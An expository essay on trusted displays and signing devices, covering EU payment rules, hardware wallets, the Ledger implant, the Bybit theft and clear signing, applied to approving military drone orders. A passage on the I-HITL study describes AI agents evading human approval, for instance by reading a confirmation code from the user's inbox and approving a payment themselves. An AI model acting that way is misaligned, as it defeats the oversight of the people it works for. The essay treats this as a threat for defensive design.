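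Some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they can't accept a payee's full IBAN, which contains letters. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the code to include a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, provided that the scheme meets all four conditions. A bank would take a risk by using only the last four digits, because a thief whose account ended in the same digits could receive the money without invalidating the code.

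The screen may also accurately show an IBAN that belongs to the wrong person. If a fraudster posing as the landlord sends the payer his own IBAN, the display, the code and the transfer all match, and the fraudster receives the rent. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* reported that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will require banks to check the IBAN against the account holder's name before any transfer, as they already do for instant payments in euros.

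The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps dynamic linking and the principle that a payment made to the given identifier counts as correctly executed with regard to the payee. It was not yet law in early November. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council had adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none and that Parliament had yet to vote. In the meantime, the 2018 regulation applies.

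### The rules applied to a military order

These laws would probably not bind a military signing system. eIDAS excludes trust services used only within closed systems that result from national law or from an agreement among a defined set of participants. A ministry's network for sending orders to drones looks like such a system. The ministry could still copy the rules into its own specification.

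The clauses that protect the key and forbid altering the data would work unchanged for military orders. Dynamic linking adds the requirement to protect what the screen shows. Without its single-use codes, an enemy could record a signed order and send it to the drones again days later.

eIDAS also distinguishes a signature, which a natural person creates, from an electronic seal, which comes from a legal person such as a company and vouches for the origin and integrity of data. If a ministry's server automatically sealed every outgoing order, the drones could verify that the order came from the ministry, but no official need have approved it. They should therefore insist on signatures.

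The sentence about presenting the document is too weak for approving military orders. A military version would have to turn the prohibition into a duty to show the order. The standard for batch payments would also be too weak. If an order listed forty targets, a device would meet that standard by letting the official scroll through them, even if she never did.

Other clauses were written for the pace and stakes of commerce. eIDAS gives a provider up to 24 hours after a request to publish a certificate's revocation. That may be tolerable for contracts, but a thief with an official's device and PIN could send a great many orders in a day, and drones whose radios are jammed would not receive the notice at all. The planned payment regulation generally stops payers from revoking a payment order once their bank has received it, but a commander must be able to recall drones. Banks may also skip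 strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits, and for payees on a list the customer has approved. These exemptions are reasonable because the sums are small or the payee is familiar, and a bank can often refund a mistake, but a mistaken strike on a pre-approved target could not be undone.

Payment rules assume that a few fields determine the outcome, and this assumption is the hardest part to apply to military orders. An order could also have two fields, an action and a place. If the coordinates are wrong, a strike on them still follows the order exactly, just as a transfer to the wrong IBAN counts as correctly executed. Banks can check an IBAN against a name because the payee's bank records who owns the account, but nobody keeps an equally reliable record of what is at every set of coordinates at a given moment. An order can also be carried out in more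 than one way. A bank does only one thing with an amount and a payee, but a force told to "disable the radar near the bridge" could jam it, cut its power or blow it up, and might not choose until an hour after the official had signed.

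## How a trusted display is built

Payment law expects a payer to see the true amount and payee, but many signing devices have no screen to show them on. A smart card, the plastic card with a chip that banks and governments issue, can store a private key and make signatures, but its owner has to rely on the machine she inserts it into to show her what she is signing. *Smart Cards in Hostile Environments*, a 1996 paper by Gobioff, Smith and colleagues, describes how a corrupt shop could exploit this. The shop's terminal displays a $10 charge for a watch battery but sends the card a $1,000 charge for a gold watch, which the card pays when the customer approves. The paper ends by asking how the owner of such a card could make sure that it signed only the documents she had approved, which is also the defence official's problem.

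### What a signer needs

Gobioff and colleagues treat the card and its owner as two parties who exchange messages through a machine that neither controls. They call a message trusted if the receiver can be confident that the other party sent it recently and that nobody has altered it. A message is private if no outsider can read it. If messages are trusted in both directions, the owner can approve payments safely even when outsiders can read the messages.

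A card doesn't need both a full screen and a full keyboard for this. If it has a small screen, it can display the "$1,000" charge that the terminal sent, and the customer can stop the payment with a single yes-or-no signal, pulling the card out. If it has a keypad and one lamp, the customer can type in the $10 she sees on the terminal, and the lamp warns her that this differs from the $1,000 the card received.

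Only the version with a screen is practical for orders to drones, because the official can read a mission plan on a device and press one button, but she can't be expected to type in the whole plan.

A screen can also protect a PIN that the owner has to enter on a hostile machine. The card displays a random digit $r$, and the owner presses "up" on the terminal until the card shows her real digit $p$. The terminal learns only the number of presses,

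$$d = p - r \bmod 10,$$

and since every value of $r$ was equally likely, $d$ reveals nothing about $p$. The method fails if someone can watch the card's screen as well as the presses. Without any extra hardware, the owner would have to memorise a large codebook or do encryption in her head, which the 1996 paper calls "beyond the ability of most normal human beings".

The signer also needs a protected key. Storing the key in a chip makes it hard to copy, but not impossible. By 1996, researchers had shown that they could work out keys from how long a device took to calculate, or from errors they provoked in its processor.

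### Card readers with a screen and keypad

One remedy in the 1996 paper is a portable reader that the customer owns. The shop's terminal loads the charge onto her card. She then puts the card in her reader to check the charge, and returns the card to the terminal only if she agrees. Gobioff and colleagues thought this too awkward for many shops. They also noted that a customer willing to carry a reader might as well connect it to the terminal and do without the card.

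Card readers suit home banking better. In the EMV-CAP scheme, the customer puts her bank card into a small reader with a screen and keypad. To approve a transfer, she can type in details such as the amount, and she copies the resulting code into the bank's website. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people can approve the actions of AI agents, classes both the reader's screen and its keypad as trusted.

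The customer has to trust the makers of the reader and the card. A compromised computer can't change the numbers she types into the reader, but it can mislead her about which numbers to type. Malware might display an instruction to "test the reader" with digits that are actually a thief's account number. A reader connected to the computer by cable spares her the typing and can display longer texts, but its software must process data from a computer that may be hostile.

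### Trusted display controllers

Another approach uses an office computer's own large screen. In 2001 Boris Balacheff and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories described a trusted display controller, a protected component inside the computer that determines what reaches the monitor. The computer draws the document as usual. When the user wants to sign, the controller displays the document as a fixed image, along with a private picture from her smart card. Other software doesn't have this picture, so it can't easily imitate the signing screen. Once she confirms, the card signs a digest of the image.

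The user must trust the controller, the card and the monitor. A tampered host can still draw a false document, but the user sees that document before signing and has a chance to reject it. If she signs, the signature covers what she saw. For military orders, the design has the same weakness as all signed pictures, because drones need data rather than a picture. The controller never became a standard part of PCs.

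### Confirmation screens on phones

Phones came closer to having a trusted display as a standard feature. Many phone processors have a trusted execution environment, which runs a small amount of software in isolation from the main operating system. Android Protected Confirmation, available on supported phones from Android 9 onwards, used this environment to take over the screen. An app submitted a message, the protected software displayed it and asked the user to confirm, and the phone then produced a signed statement that the user had approved it. According to Android's documentation, this statement should be reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android, including its kernel.

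A tampered operating system could submit a false message, but it could not show the user one message and attach their approval to another. The user still had to trust the phone's maker, because this guarantee, as Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* warns manufacturers, "relies on proper implementation".

Google has since deprecated the feature, meaning it discourages use and plans to withdraw it. In a note on the change, Android's developers explained that every manufacturer had to maintain a large amount of display code for its own models inside the protected area, that manufacturers couldn't share a single version, and that few app developers used the feature. They conceded that the more common alternatives were less secure. A change recorded in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* withdrew one deprecation notice as "inadvertent", but Breckenridge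 and colleagues still described the feature as deprecated in 2026, and they mention no equivalent on iPhones. A ministry shouldn't base a new system on the feature.

An ordinary phone app can still offer a weaker version. Breckenridge and colleagues built one, Countersign, and tested it on a Pixel 7 and an iPhone 16 Pro Max. It stops other apps from drawing over its approval screen. On Android, the service that receives the approval also checks that the phone is certified and its system software is unmodified. But the operating system draws the screen, so an attacker who takes over the operating system after those checks can show the user a false message.

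### Hardware wallets

The most widely sold signing devices with their own screens are hardware wallets, which hold the keys to people's cryptocurrency. Homoliak and Perešíni (2024) describe the usual procedure in *SoK*, a review of wallet designs. The owner connects the device to a computer and enters a passphrase. The device then displays the transfer, and she can check the details before it signs. Trezor, Ledger, KeepKey and BitLox have all sold wallets with screens.

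Some hardware wallets were built without a screen. The owner of an original Ledger Nano had to trust the computer it was plugged into to display the transfer correctly. One BitBox model displayed each transfer on the owner's smartphone, through a server run by the manufacturer, so the owner also had to trust the phone and the server. The ELLIPAL wallet has a screen and camera, and exchanges data with the host only through QR codes. This removes the cable, but the wallet's software still has to process whatever the host puts into the code.

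The path from the secure chip to the screen and buttons varies between models too. In Ledger's Stax and Flex, the secure chip controls the touchscreen directly, according to Breckenridge and colleagues. In the Nano X, a separate microcontroller reads the buttons, and the secure chip checks that microcontroller's software each time the device starts. A weakness in this path can undermine even an excellent chip. Rashid (2018), in *breaking ledger security model*, traced a flaw in the earlier Nano S to the custom design Ledger had used to work around its secure chip's limits. The flaw let an attacker compromise a wallet before its buyer received it, without any malware on the buyer's computer.

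Even if the wallet is sound, a tampered host can send it the wrong transfer, which the owner may approve without noticing. The host can also withhold transfers or send data that the wallet can't turn into readable text. Faults in the wallet's own software can make the screen show the wrong information.

### Military screens that combine networks

Armed forces keep secret and less secret information on physically separate networks, so an officer may have several computers on one desk. The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor shows all of these computers on one screen. Mark Beaumont and Jim McCarthy of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group described it with Toby Murray in 2016. Each computer sends its picture to a hardware box, which combines the pictures into a single desktop and sends keyboard and mouse input to one computer at a time. The box relies on small hardware components instead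 of trusted software, so there is much less to inspect than in an operating system.

The officer must trust the box and its wiring. A tampered computer on the less secret network can't read the secret window through the box, but it can display anything in its own window. The compositor therefore keeps the networks separate but doesn't check whether what each computer displays is true. If an official approved drone orders through a compositor, a hacked computer on the secret network could still show her a false order. She would also need a signing device, perhaps with its own reserved area on the combined screen.

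### The trusted path

A trusted path is a direct connection between a person and the protected part of a system, which other software can neither imitate nor intercept. It must assure the person that the protected part produced what she sees, and let the protected part verify that a person responded. The US Defense Department required a trusted path in its 1980s criteria for highly secure computers.

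A separate device largely solves the first problem, since the host can't draw on its screen. On a shared screen, the protected software needs a mark that other programs can't copy, such as the private picture in Hewlett-Packard's design, a lamp that only the protected hardware can light, or a strip of the screen that no other program can reach. The mark protects users only if they notice when it is missing. Even with a separate device, a hacked computer could display "Device screen faulty, please check the order here and press approve", and some officials would comply.

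How the button is wired matters more than its shape. Accessibility tools, which help disabled people operate their phones, also let software tap the screen and enter text. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore don't trust input from a touchscreen if the AI agent controls the device. They trust a wallet's buttons, and a phone's side button or fingerprint sensor when the signal goes straight to protected hardware.

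A genuine button press is of little use without a genuine screen, because the press only means "yes" and the device attaches it to whatever order is waiting. FIDO2 security keys, the small USB devices that people touch to log in, therefore aren't enough for approving orders. They have well-protected cryptographic keys and a trusted button, but no display.

### Approvals that software cannot give

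Breckenridge and colleagues developed I-HITL, short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", because AI agents can often get round the checks meant to keep a person in charge. If a service e-mails its user a code to approve a payment, an agent with access to her inbox can read the code and approve the payment itself. I-HITL moves the approval to a device that the agent can't control. When the user enrols the device, it creates a signing key and proves, with a certificate from its manufacturer, that the key is inside genuine hardware. For each request, the device displays the message $m$ and signs it only after a physical action by the user. The service then accepts a proof $\pi$ only if it passes a check with the enrolled public key $vk$, and the protocol must guarantee that

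$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \pi) = 1 \implies \text{the person was shown } m \text{ and approved it}.$$

The strong form of I-HITL must hold even if the person wants to hand her approvals over to an agent, so she must not be able to export the key. An official tired of clearing routine patrols, for example, couldn't give her key to an AI assistant. Among the devices compared, the Wultra Talisman, a token that banks and companies issue, meets this standard, as do Ledger wallets with a purpose-built app. A bank card in a reader meets only the weaker form, which assumes that the card's owner is honest.

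The guarantee has limits that matter for a chain of command. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent can't physically press a button, though a determined user could build a machine to do it. The official could also lend the device to a colleague, unless it required her fingerprint for every approval. Breckenridge and colleagues do not address whether people understand the requests or approve them all without reading.

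### The implant in Ledger wallets

On 9 October 2026, thieves emptied the accounts of people who had bought Ledger wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research company Bitquery that the thieves took about $102 million from some 315 accounts. Ledger had not confirmed a figure by early November.

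Ledger attributed the thefts to extra hardware that someone had hidden in the wallets (Martin, 2026, *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases*). When an owner sets up a Ledger, the screen shows 24 words for her to write down. Anyone who has these words can recreate her keys on another device. The implant read the words from the data going to the screen and sent them over the mobile phone network. The thieves later used them to take the money.

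Joe Grand, a hardware specialist, had taken apart an earlier version of the implant from a Nano X and warned Ledger in March. His slides, *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026), explain how it worked. A tiny processor listened to the wires between the secure chip and the screen, compared the patterns of dots with stored shapes of the letters a to z, and passed any it recognised to a mobile modem. Whoever installed the implant had fitted a smaller battery to make room and altered the circuit so that the battery always appeared full. According to Zetter, many of the implants found in October seem to be refined versions of this one.

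The October implant did not alter the secure chip or the wallet's software, so the maker's authenticity check could still succeed (Šrámek, 2026, *LTE implantát v kryptopeněžence od Ledgeru i Trezoru*). *These Supposedly Super Secure Ledger Blockchain Wallets Are Secretly Draining User's Crypto* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a report that the implant also monitored the buttons, which Ledger's statement doesn't mention. Nobody has reported that it changed the words on the screen, pressed a button or made a wallet sign a false transfer. In the 1996 paper's terms, the screen remained trusted but was no longer private. Reading the screen was enough for the theft because the wallet had displayed a copy of the key on it.

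A military device should therefore never display its key or a backup of it. If an official loses her device, the ministry can enrol a new one with a new key, as Countersign does. A similar implant could still read every order the official reviewed and reveal the plans to an enemy. It would also defeat any system in which the official approves an order by copying a code from the device to her computer, because an attacker who received the code could enter it himself. Approval by a button connected directly to the secure chip would still be safe from an implant that could only read data.

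An implant could change what the screen shows as well as listen. Grand lists false signals and interception among the general capabilities of such hardware. A chip placed within the connection to the screen, instead of beside it, might replace "armed" with "unarmed" while the secure chip worked perfectly. This would be harder to build, but a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than most thieves.

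It isn't yet clear how the implants got into the wallets. Ledger suggested that resellers had bought stock from unofficial sources or resold returned devices. A customer who found implants in two wallets from different MediaMarkt stores in Germany told Zetter that he suspected Ledger's own supply chain. Šrámek reports that a third implant turned up in a Ledger Flex bought at an airport in Singapore. On 30 October, the rival maker Trezor warned of a similar find in one of its wallets from CryptoBilis. Grand describes an earlier method, in which criminals replaced the processor in Trezor wallets so that buyers received recovery phrases chosen in advance.

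These cases undermine the usual advice to buy from an authorised seller and run the authenticity check. The check covers the secure chip and its software, but not a circuit board hidden next to them. A ministry would also have to compare the inside of each device with reference pictures, as Grand recommends, and dismantle samples from every delivery. Threshold approval would be little help if all six officials received their devices from one tampered batch.

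### Updates and the receiving machine

Software updates can change what a device displays as thoroughly as new hardware can. Whoever controls the updates could install a version that hides the weapons setting, so a ministry might require several people to sign each one. The receiving system could also request proof of which software the device runs. But Breckenridge and colleagues caution that such proof applies only at the moment of the check, and an attacker may take over the device afterwards.

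They also assume that the service on the other end is honest and carries out exactly the approved action. This is reasonable for a bank's server in a locked room, but a drone can crash in enemy territory or lose contact, and its AI may misread the order. An attacker can also cause harm by delaying or reordering genuine approvals. Suppose the official orders a friendly patrol to leave the bridge and then orders a strike on the bridge. If a hacked host holds back the first order and delivers the second, the drones receive a valid order to strike while the patrol is still there.

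A military version would therefore need protection from the factory to the drone:

| Part | What could go wrong | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A thief copies it and signs orders alone | A chip that creates the key and never exports or displays it |
| Parser, the software that interprets the order | A malformed order takes over the device, or the drones interpret it differently | A small fixed format, the same rules at both ends, and rejection of everything else |
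| Screen | An implant reads or replaces the text | A protected connection to the secure chip, inside a sealed case |
| Button | Software or an added chip imitates a press | Direct wiring to the secure chip, and a PIN or fingerprint for each approval |
| Updates | A new version displays false text | Several signatures on each update, and no return to older versions |
| Supply chain | Someone adds hardware before delivery | Controlled delivery, internal inspection, and separate batches for different approvers |
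| Machine that receives the order | It accepts an impostor's key, an old order or orders in the wrong sequence | Protected public keys, order numbers and expiry times, all checked outside the AI |

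## Blind signing and the Bybit theft

The owner of a hardware wallet may have to approve data she can't read, even if the wallet's screen is well protected. This is called blind signing, and it became routine in decentralised finance (DeFi), which is lending and trading through programs on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. In his talk *DeFi Can't Move Forward Without Clear Signing*, Ledger's technology chief, Charles Guillemet (2024), admitted that blind signing had been "the default way of signing transactions" in DeFi. Three months later, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit with an order that three executives had each approved on a separate device.

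### Why devices show unreadable data

A simple payment has a recipient and an amount, which any wallet can display. To use a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, the owner instead signs a contract call, which contains the program's address, a short code for one of its functions, and the parameters for that function. On Ethereum, the blockchain in the Bybit case, the code takes four bytes and each simple parameter takes 32. The code and two parameters therefore take 68 bytes, or 136 characters in the usual notation, which fit on two screens of 80 characters.

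The device can show all of those characters without being able to explain them. The parameter 800000000 might mean 800 units of a dollar-linked token, if that token counts in millionths, but the device can't tell that from the number alone. The function's name isn't enough either. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) points out that the same transfer function can behave differently between tokens, because some deduct a fee. To describe a call in words, the device needs specific knowledge of the program being called.

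Ledger tried to supply this knowledge with a separate app for each service. In June 2025 Trail of Bits, a security company, counted fewer than 200 such apps, many of them for simple wallets, while major services had none. Developers had to spend time and money on each app, then build another for every other brand of device. A wallet that refused everything it couldn't decode would have shut its owner out of many services, so wallets showed the raw data or a digest and let her sign.

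Browser-based wallets had the same problem. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested them and found 12 that still let a website request a signature on a bare digest without warning the user, a feature that had already cost users more than $70 million. Only three of the 12 makers answered when the researchers alerted them.

The EIP-712 standard helped by sending the data as named fields, such as "to" and "value", which some devices can display. But one field may contain another contract call, which the device shows as a string of raw data.

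Signers can't read raw data or digests directly, but an expert with the right software can decode raw data to find out what the order does. Nobody can recover an order from its digest, so a signer can only compare the digest with one from another source.

### The theft of 21 February 2025

Bybit, based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a wallet made by Safe. The wallet was itself a smart contract, and it released money only with signatures from three of six key holders. They read each transfer on Safe's website and signed it with a Ledger. Companies call such a reserve a cold wallet, meaning one kept offline. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines (2025), in *The Bybit/Safe Hack*, put "cold" in quotation marks because a website and a Ledger plugged into a computer are not offline. (Their company, Dfns, sells a competing system.)

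The attackers first broke into a Safe developer's computer, which gave them access to the cloud storage behind Safe's website. On 18 February they placed two programs of their own on Ethereum, and on 19 February they replaced a script that the website sent to users' browsers, according to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025). Safe's customers other than Bybit noticed nothing. Sygnia, the security firm Bybit hired to investigate, found in its interim report that the script acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

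Two days later Bybit set out to move 30,000 ether to the wallet it used for daily business. The website showed this transfer correctly. When a key holder signed, the script sent different data to the signing device, then restored the original transfer once it had the signature. The most detailed reconstruction, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) of the security company NCC Group, concludes that the next key holder received the genuine transfer with a signature that did not match it. An ordinary signature check would have detected the mismatch. Safe's server apparently made no such check, and Safe added one after the theft.

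Sygnia found the altered script in the browser caches of all three signers' computers (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The substitution therefore worked three times, and the attackers got three valid signatures on the same false order.

The false order changed the wallet's rules instead of moving money. A Safe wallet holds its funds in one contract, which stores the address of another contract containing the rules. The order made the wallet run one of the attackers' programs as if it were the wallet's own code, an operation called a delegate call. That program replaced the stored address with the address of the attackers' second program, which did not require three signatures. The attackers then emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ether and some related tokens. The key holders thought they were moving about 7% of that ether.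 Two minutes after the false order went through, the attackers restored the website's original script.

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* put the loss at about $1.46 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group. Bybit (2026) announced in August that it had sued North Korea in an American court and obtained a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets.

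The investigators found no break in the cryptography and no intrusion into Bybit's systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website. The theft was still possible because the attackers changed the copy of the website that users received, not the code that reviewers read. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that auditors had examined the wallet's contract but not the interface on which people approved transfers. It also finds that attacks on people and procedures, rather than code, caused between 65% and 75% of yearly losses from 2023 to 2025.

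### What the signers could have known

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of the three to sign. He was at home in Singapore, according to a New York Times interview carried in Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said he had checked that the web address was Safe's and that the destination on the page was right. Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* quotes him as saying he "didn't check fully" on his Ledger, while CertiK reports that he said he did not verify the data there at all. Half an hour after he signed, his finance chief called to tell him the ether was gone.

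Zhou made both of his checks on the host, where the attackers controlled the page. The web address was genuine because they had altered the real site. The Ledger's screen was the only one in front of him that the script couldn't rewrite. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked in The Block whether the signers had been signing blind or had failed to verify properly.

The answer depends on what the Ledgers displayed, and nobody appears to have published a record of that. Marc (2026), in *What Blind Signing Actually Means*, writes that each Ledger showed only digests. Rivas and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a device unable to display the named fields would have required blind signing. They show how the false order would have looked on a different device, the Trezor Model T, which can display those fields.

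If the Ledgers showed digests, Zhou couldn't have detected the fraud just by reading them. The digests differed from those of the genuine transfer, but he could have discovered this only by computing the genuine ones on a computer that the attackers didn't control. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends doing this on a separate workstation and comparing the results byte by byte. The company concedes elsewhere that this takes several minutes per transaction and that few people, if any, do it routinely.

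If the Ledgers showed the fields, the signers could have seen that something was wrong. The amount was 0 instead of 30,000 ether, the destination was a strange address, and the operation type was 1, for a delegate call, instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer. The signers couldn't have learned from these fields that they were about to give away control of the wallet. The attackers had also named their function "transfer", and Bybit had approved a legitimate delegate call in January to move some tokens, so a 1 had appeared before. But a signer who expected 30,000 and saw 0 had enough reason to reject the transaction, even without understanding what it would do.

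Cyfrin treats Zhou's omission as the decisive failure. Marc, who develops a tool for checking Safe transactions, blames the workflow and insists that the signers were careful and reviewed everything. Zhou's own account contradicts the claim that they reviewed everything, but Marc is right that more effort on the host would not have helped. If a signer had copied the transaction from Safe's page into a separate decoder, the decoder would have accurately described the transfer on the page, but a different transaction was going to the Ledger.

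### How three approvals fail together

A threshold rule is supposed to cover for one person's lapse. Suppose that each of three approvers has a 0.2 chance of missing a false order, and that their mistakes are independent. All three then miss it with probability

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or once in 125 attempts. Now suppose that all three rely on the same falsified page. If the page is good enough to deceive the first approver, it will very probably deceive the second and third, who are looking at the same thing. The chance that all three fail is then close to the chance that the page deceives anyone at all. If that is 0.9, three signatures give little more protection than one, and neither would six.

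Most real systems lie somewhere between these cases. Let $c$ be the chance that an attacker has falsified a view that deceives everyone, and $p$ the chance that each approver misses a false order on her own. Then

$$P(\text{all three miss}) = c + (1-c)\,p^3.$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $p = 0.2$, the result is about 0.058, seven times the figure for independent mistakes. Training that halved $p$ to 0.1 would only bring it down to 0.051. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared view, so that is where money spent on security would do most good. (These probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured them for a board of officials.)

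Even the figure of 0.008 depends on a detail of the rule. It applies if the order goes to three people and one refusal stops it. If the order goes to all six key holders and any three signatures suffice, the attacker needs only three of the six to miss it:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{6} \binom{6}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{6-k} \approx 0.099.$$

That is twelve times as likely, even though every approver is as careful as before and their mistakes are independent. Letting a single rejection halt the order until someone has explained the rejection would close this gap, but it would also let one stubborn or disloyal official block any mission.

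Approvers' mistakes are independent only if the approvers have separate devices, decoding software, and sources for what the order should say. Bybit's signers had separate devices, but all three used Safe's website to decode the data. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a system in which independent signers each decode the exact bytes to be signed, so that no single display determines what everyone approves. Using decoding programs from different teams helps catch bad orders, but the programs will sometimes disagree about a good order and raise a false alarm.

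An approver who reads an accurate description of an order still has to compare it with a separate source, and this step is easy to forget. If she learned about the transfer from the same website that displays it, an attacker can invent a transfer that nobody at the company wanted, and the description will match what she was told.

Separate computers are not enough if one attacker can reach them all. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business that used Safe. According to CertiK, they infected several developers' machines rather than the website, by posing as a former contractor and sending a file containing malware. Each infected machine then displayed a legitimate transaction while sending a malicious one to the hardware wallet. Simulating the transaction beforehand did not reveal the attack. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack*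 (2025), written on the day of the Bybit theft, assumed that the same thing had happened there, but forensic reports soon pointed to Safe's website instead.

People can also undo the independence that the equipment provides. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks brought no significant reduction in medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, reports that a two-signature rule had produced checks that were "performative at best". The nurses were short of time and knew the patients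 and the drugs. Executives who move money between the same two wallets every few weeks, or officials who approve the same patrol every morning, are in much the same position.

### A board that shares one planning system

A ministry that had officials sign orders to drones could easily repeat Bybit's arrangement. Suppose a board of six, three of whom must sign, uses one planning system. The system drafts the order, shows each official a map and a summary on her desk computer, and passes the data to her signing device. An intruder who altered the summary could make it describe an unarmed patrol to all of them while their devices displayed the hash of an order for an armed attack.

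If the system's AI confuses the river bridge with a railway bridge ten kilometres away and also writes the summary, all the officials will read about the river bridge and sign an order for the railway bridge, even though no intruder is involved.

To avoid this, each official's device would have to decode the order itself. Preferably, the decoding software would come from someone other than the planning system's supplier and would not be the same on every device. The commander who wants the mission would also have to tell the officials the action, place, time and weapons by telephone, on paper or by some other means outside the planning system. If this statement arrived as an attachment in the planning system, the intruder could rewrite it to match the false order. The hospital studies also suggest hiding each official's decision from the others until all of them have decided.

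None of these measures would help if the officials shared a false belief about the target. Three people with separate devices can all approve a strike on an empty building because they have all read the same mistaken intelligence report.

The Bybit order also did its damage by changing the wallet's rules rather than by moving money. The military equivalent would be an order that appeared to send drones on patrol but replaced their stored public keys. The attacker could then send his own orders without deceiving anyone. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed, and that a contract limited to plain transfers would not have allowed the delegate call. Drones could likewise accept changes to their keys or rules only through a separate type of order that has its own format and requires more signatures. They would reject any such change in a mission order,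 however many valid signatures it had.

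## Clear signing and how it has failed

Bybit's signers needed devices that could explain a contract call in words. In clear signing, the device decodes the data and shows what they contain before the owner approves. On 12 May 2026 a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, launched an open standard for it. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), the Foundation's announcement of the launch, gave the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign". The wallet maker Ledger had started the work in 2023. On 27 August 2026 it published three flaws that could make its devices sign something the owner had not approved.

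### Typed data

A device must separate an order into fields before it can describe the order. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, defines a format with named fields, which some devices could already display at the time of the Bybit theft. A letter, for example, might have the fields "from", "to" and "contents".

The signature covers the structure as well as the values. Let $t$ be the hash of the type description, which includes the field names, and $e$ the encoded values. The device signs the digest

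$$h = H(p \,\|\, d \,\|\, H(t \,\|\, e)),$$

where $p$ is a fixed two-byte prefix and $d$ is a number called the domain separator. If a tampered host swaps the labels "from" and "to", $t$ changes and the contract that checks the signature rejects it.

The domain separator $d$ ties the signature to one app. Two apps might both use a message called "Transfer" with the same fields, and without $d$ a signature meant for one would also work in the other. A ministry whose training drones and combat drones accept the same order format would need a different separator for each fleet.

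The prefix keeps typed messages apart from other signed data. In Ethereum's original scheme, a plain message could have the same bytes as a transaction, so a signature on the message was also valid for the transaction. Bloemen and colleagues therefore require an encoding that never gives two different messages the same bytes. They leave out protection against replay, so a program that receives the same signed message twice must handle the repeat itself.

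With typed data, the device receives each field's name and value, but not the units or the purpose of the call, so it still can't describe the order in words.

### Descriptors

A descriptor is a file that supplies the missing meaning. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, define its format, which is still officially a draft although wallets already use it. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, by a group that verifies the source code of smart contracts, goes through the descriptor for Tether (USDT), a dollar-linked token. Suppose a transaction contains a recipient's address and the number 1000000:

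1. The wallet finds the descriptor for the contract being called. It checks that the contract's address and blockchain appear in the part named "context".
2. It hashes each function description in the "display" part, such as "transfer(address,uint256)", and compares the first four bytes with the function code in the transaction.
3. The matching entry labels the action "Send" and identifies the number as an amount of tokens.
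4. The "metadata" part gives the token's name and its six decimal places, so 1000000 becomes 1 USDT.

The screen then reads "Send", "Amount 1 USDT" and "To vitalik.eth", a registered name for the recipient's address.

Descriptors resemble the signed stylesheets that Scheibelhofer proposed in 2001, because a separate file determines how the content looks. Descriptors can't contain arbitrary programs, which Sourcify says would be too much for small, isolated devices. Sourcify guesses that the restricted format can handle "maybe 99% of cases".

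### Who writes and checks them

Castillo and colleagues expect an app's developers to write its descriptor, since they know best what each function does. The developers submit the file to a public registry, which moved from Ledger to the Ethereum Foundation in 2026. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on the Ethereum website, lists the checks. The developers must supply a test transaction for every function described, and the text that a wallet should display for that transaction. Software compares the descriptor with the contract's verified interface and runs the tests. The registry's maintainers then look for malformed or malicious entries, but inclusion "does not imply audit or endorsement". *Implement ERC-7730*, another guide for developers, states that the registry "can contain low-quality or malicious entries by design".

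An auditor can sign an attestation that a descriptor faithfully describes the contract. The descriptor may reach the device through the host, which could substitute a false one if the attestation were not signed. Cyfrin has published the first round of these attestations. Each wallet maker decides whose attestations to accept. Wallets that connect to Ledger devices can leave the choice of trusted entries to Ledger's default software, according to Ledger's *How to integrate Clear Signing into your wallet*.

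If no descriptor exists, the standard recommends showing "Unknown function" with the raw data. Ledger devices fall back to blind signing. According to Trezor's *Clear Signing*, Trezor devices show a hash and a warning. An owner may therefore get readable and unreadable requests in the same session. A transaction with a descriptor can also contain an inner call without one, and the wallet may then show only a hash of that call.

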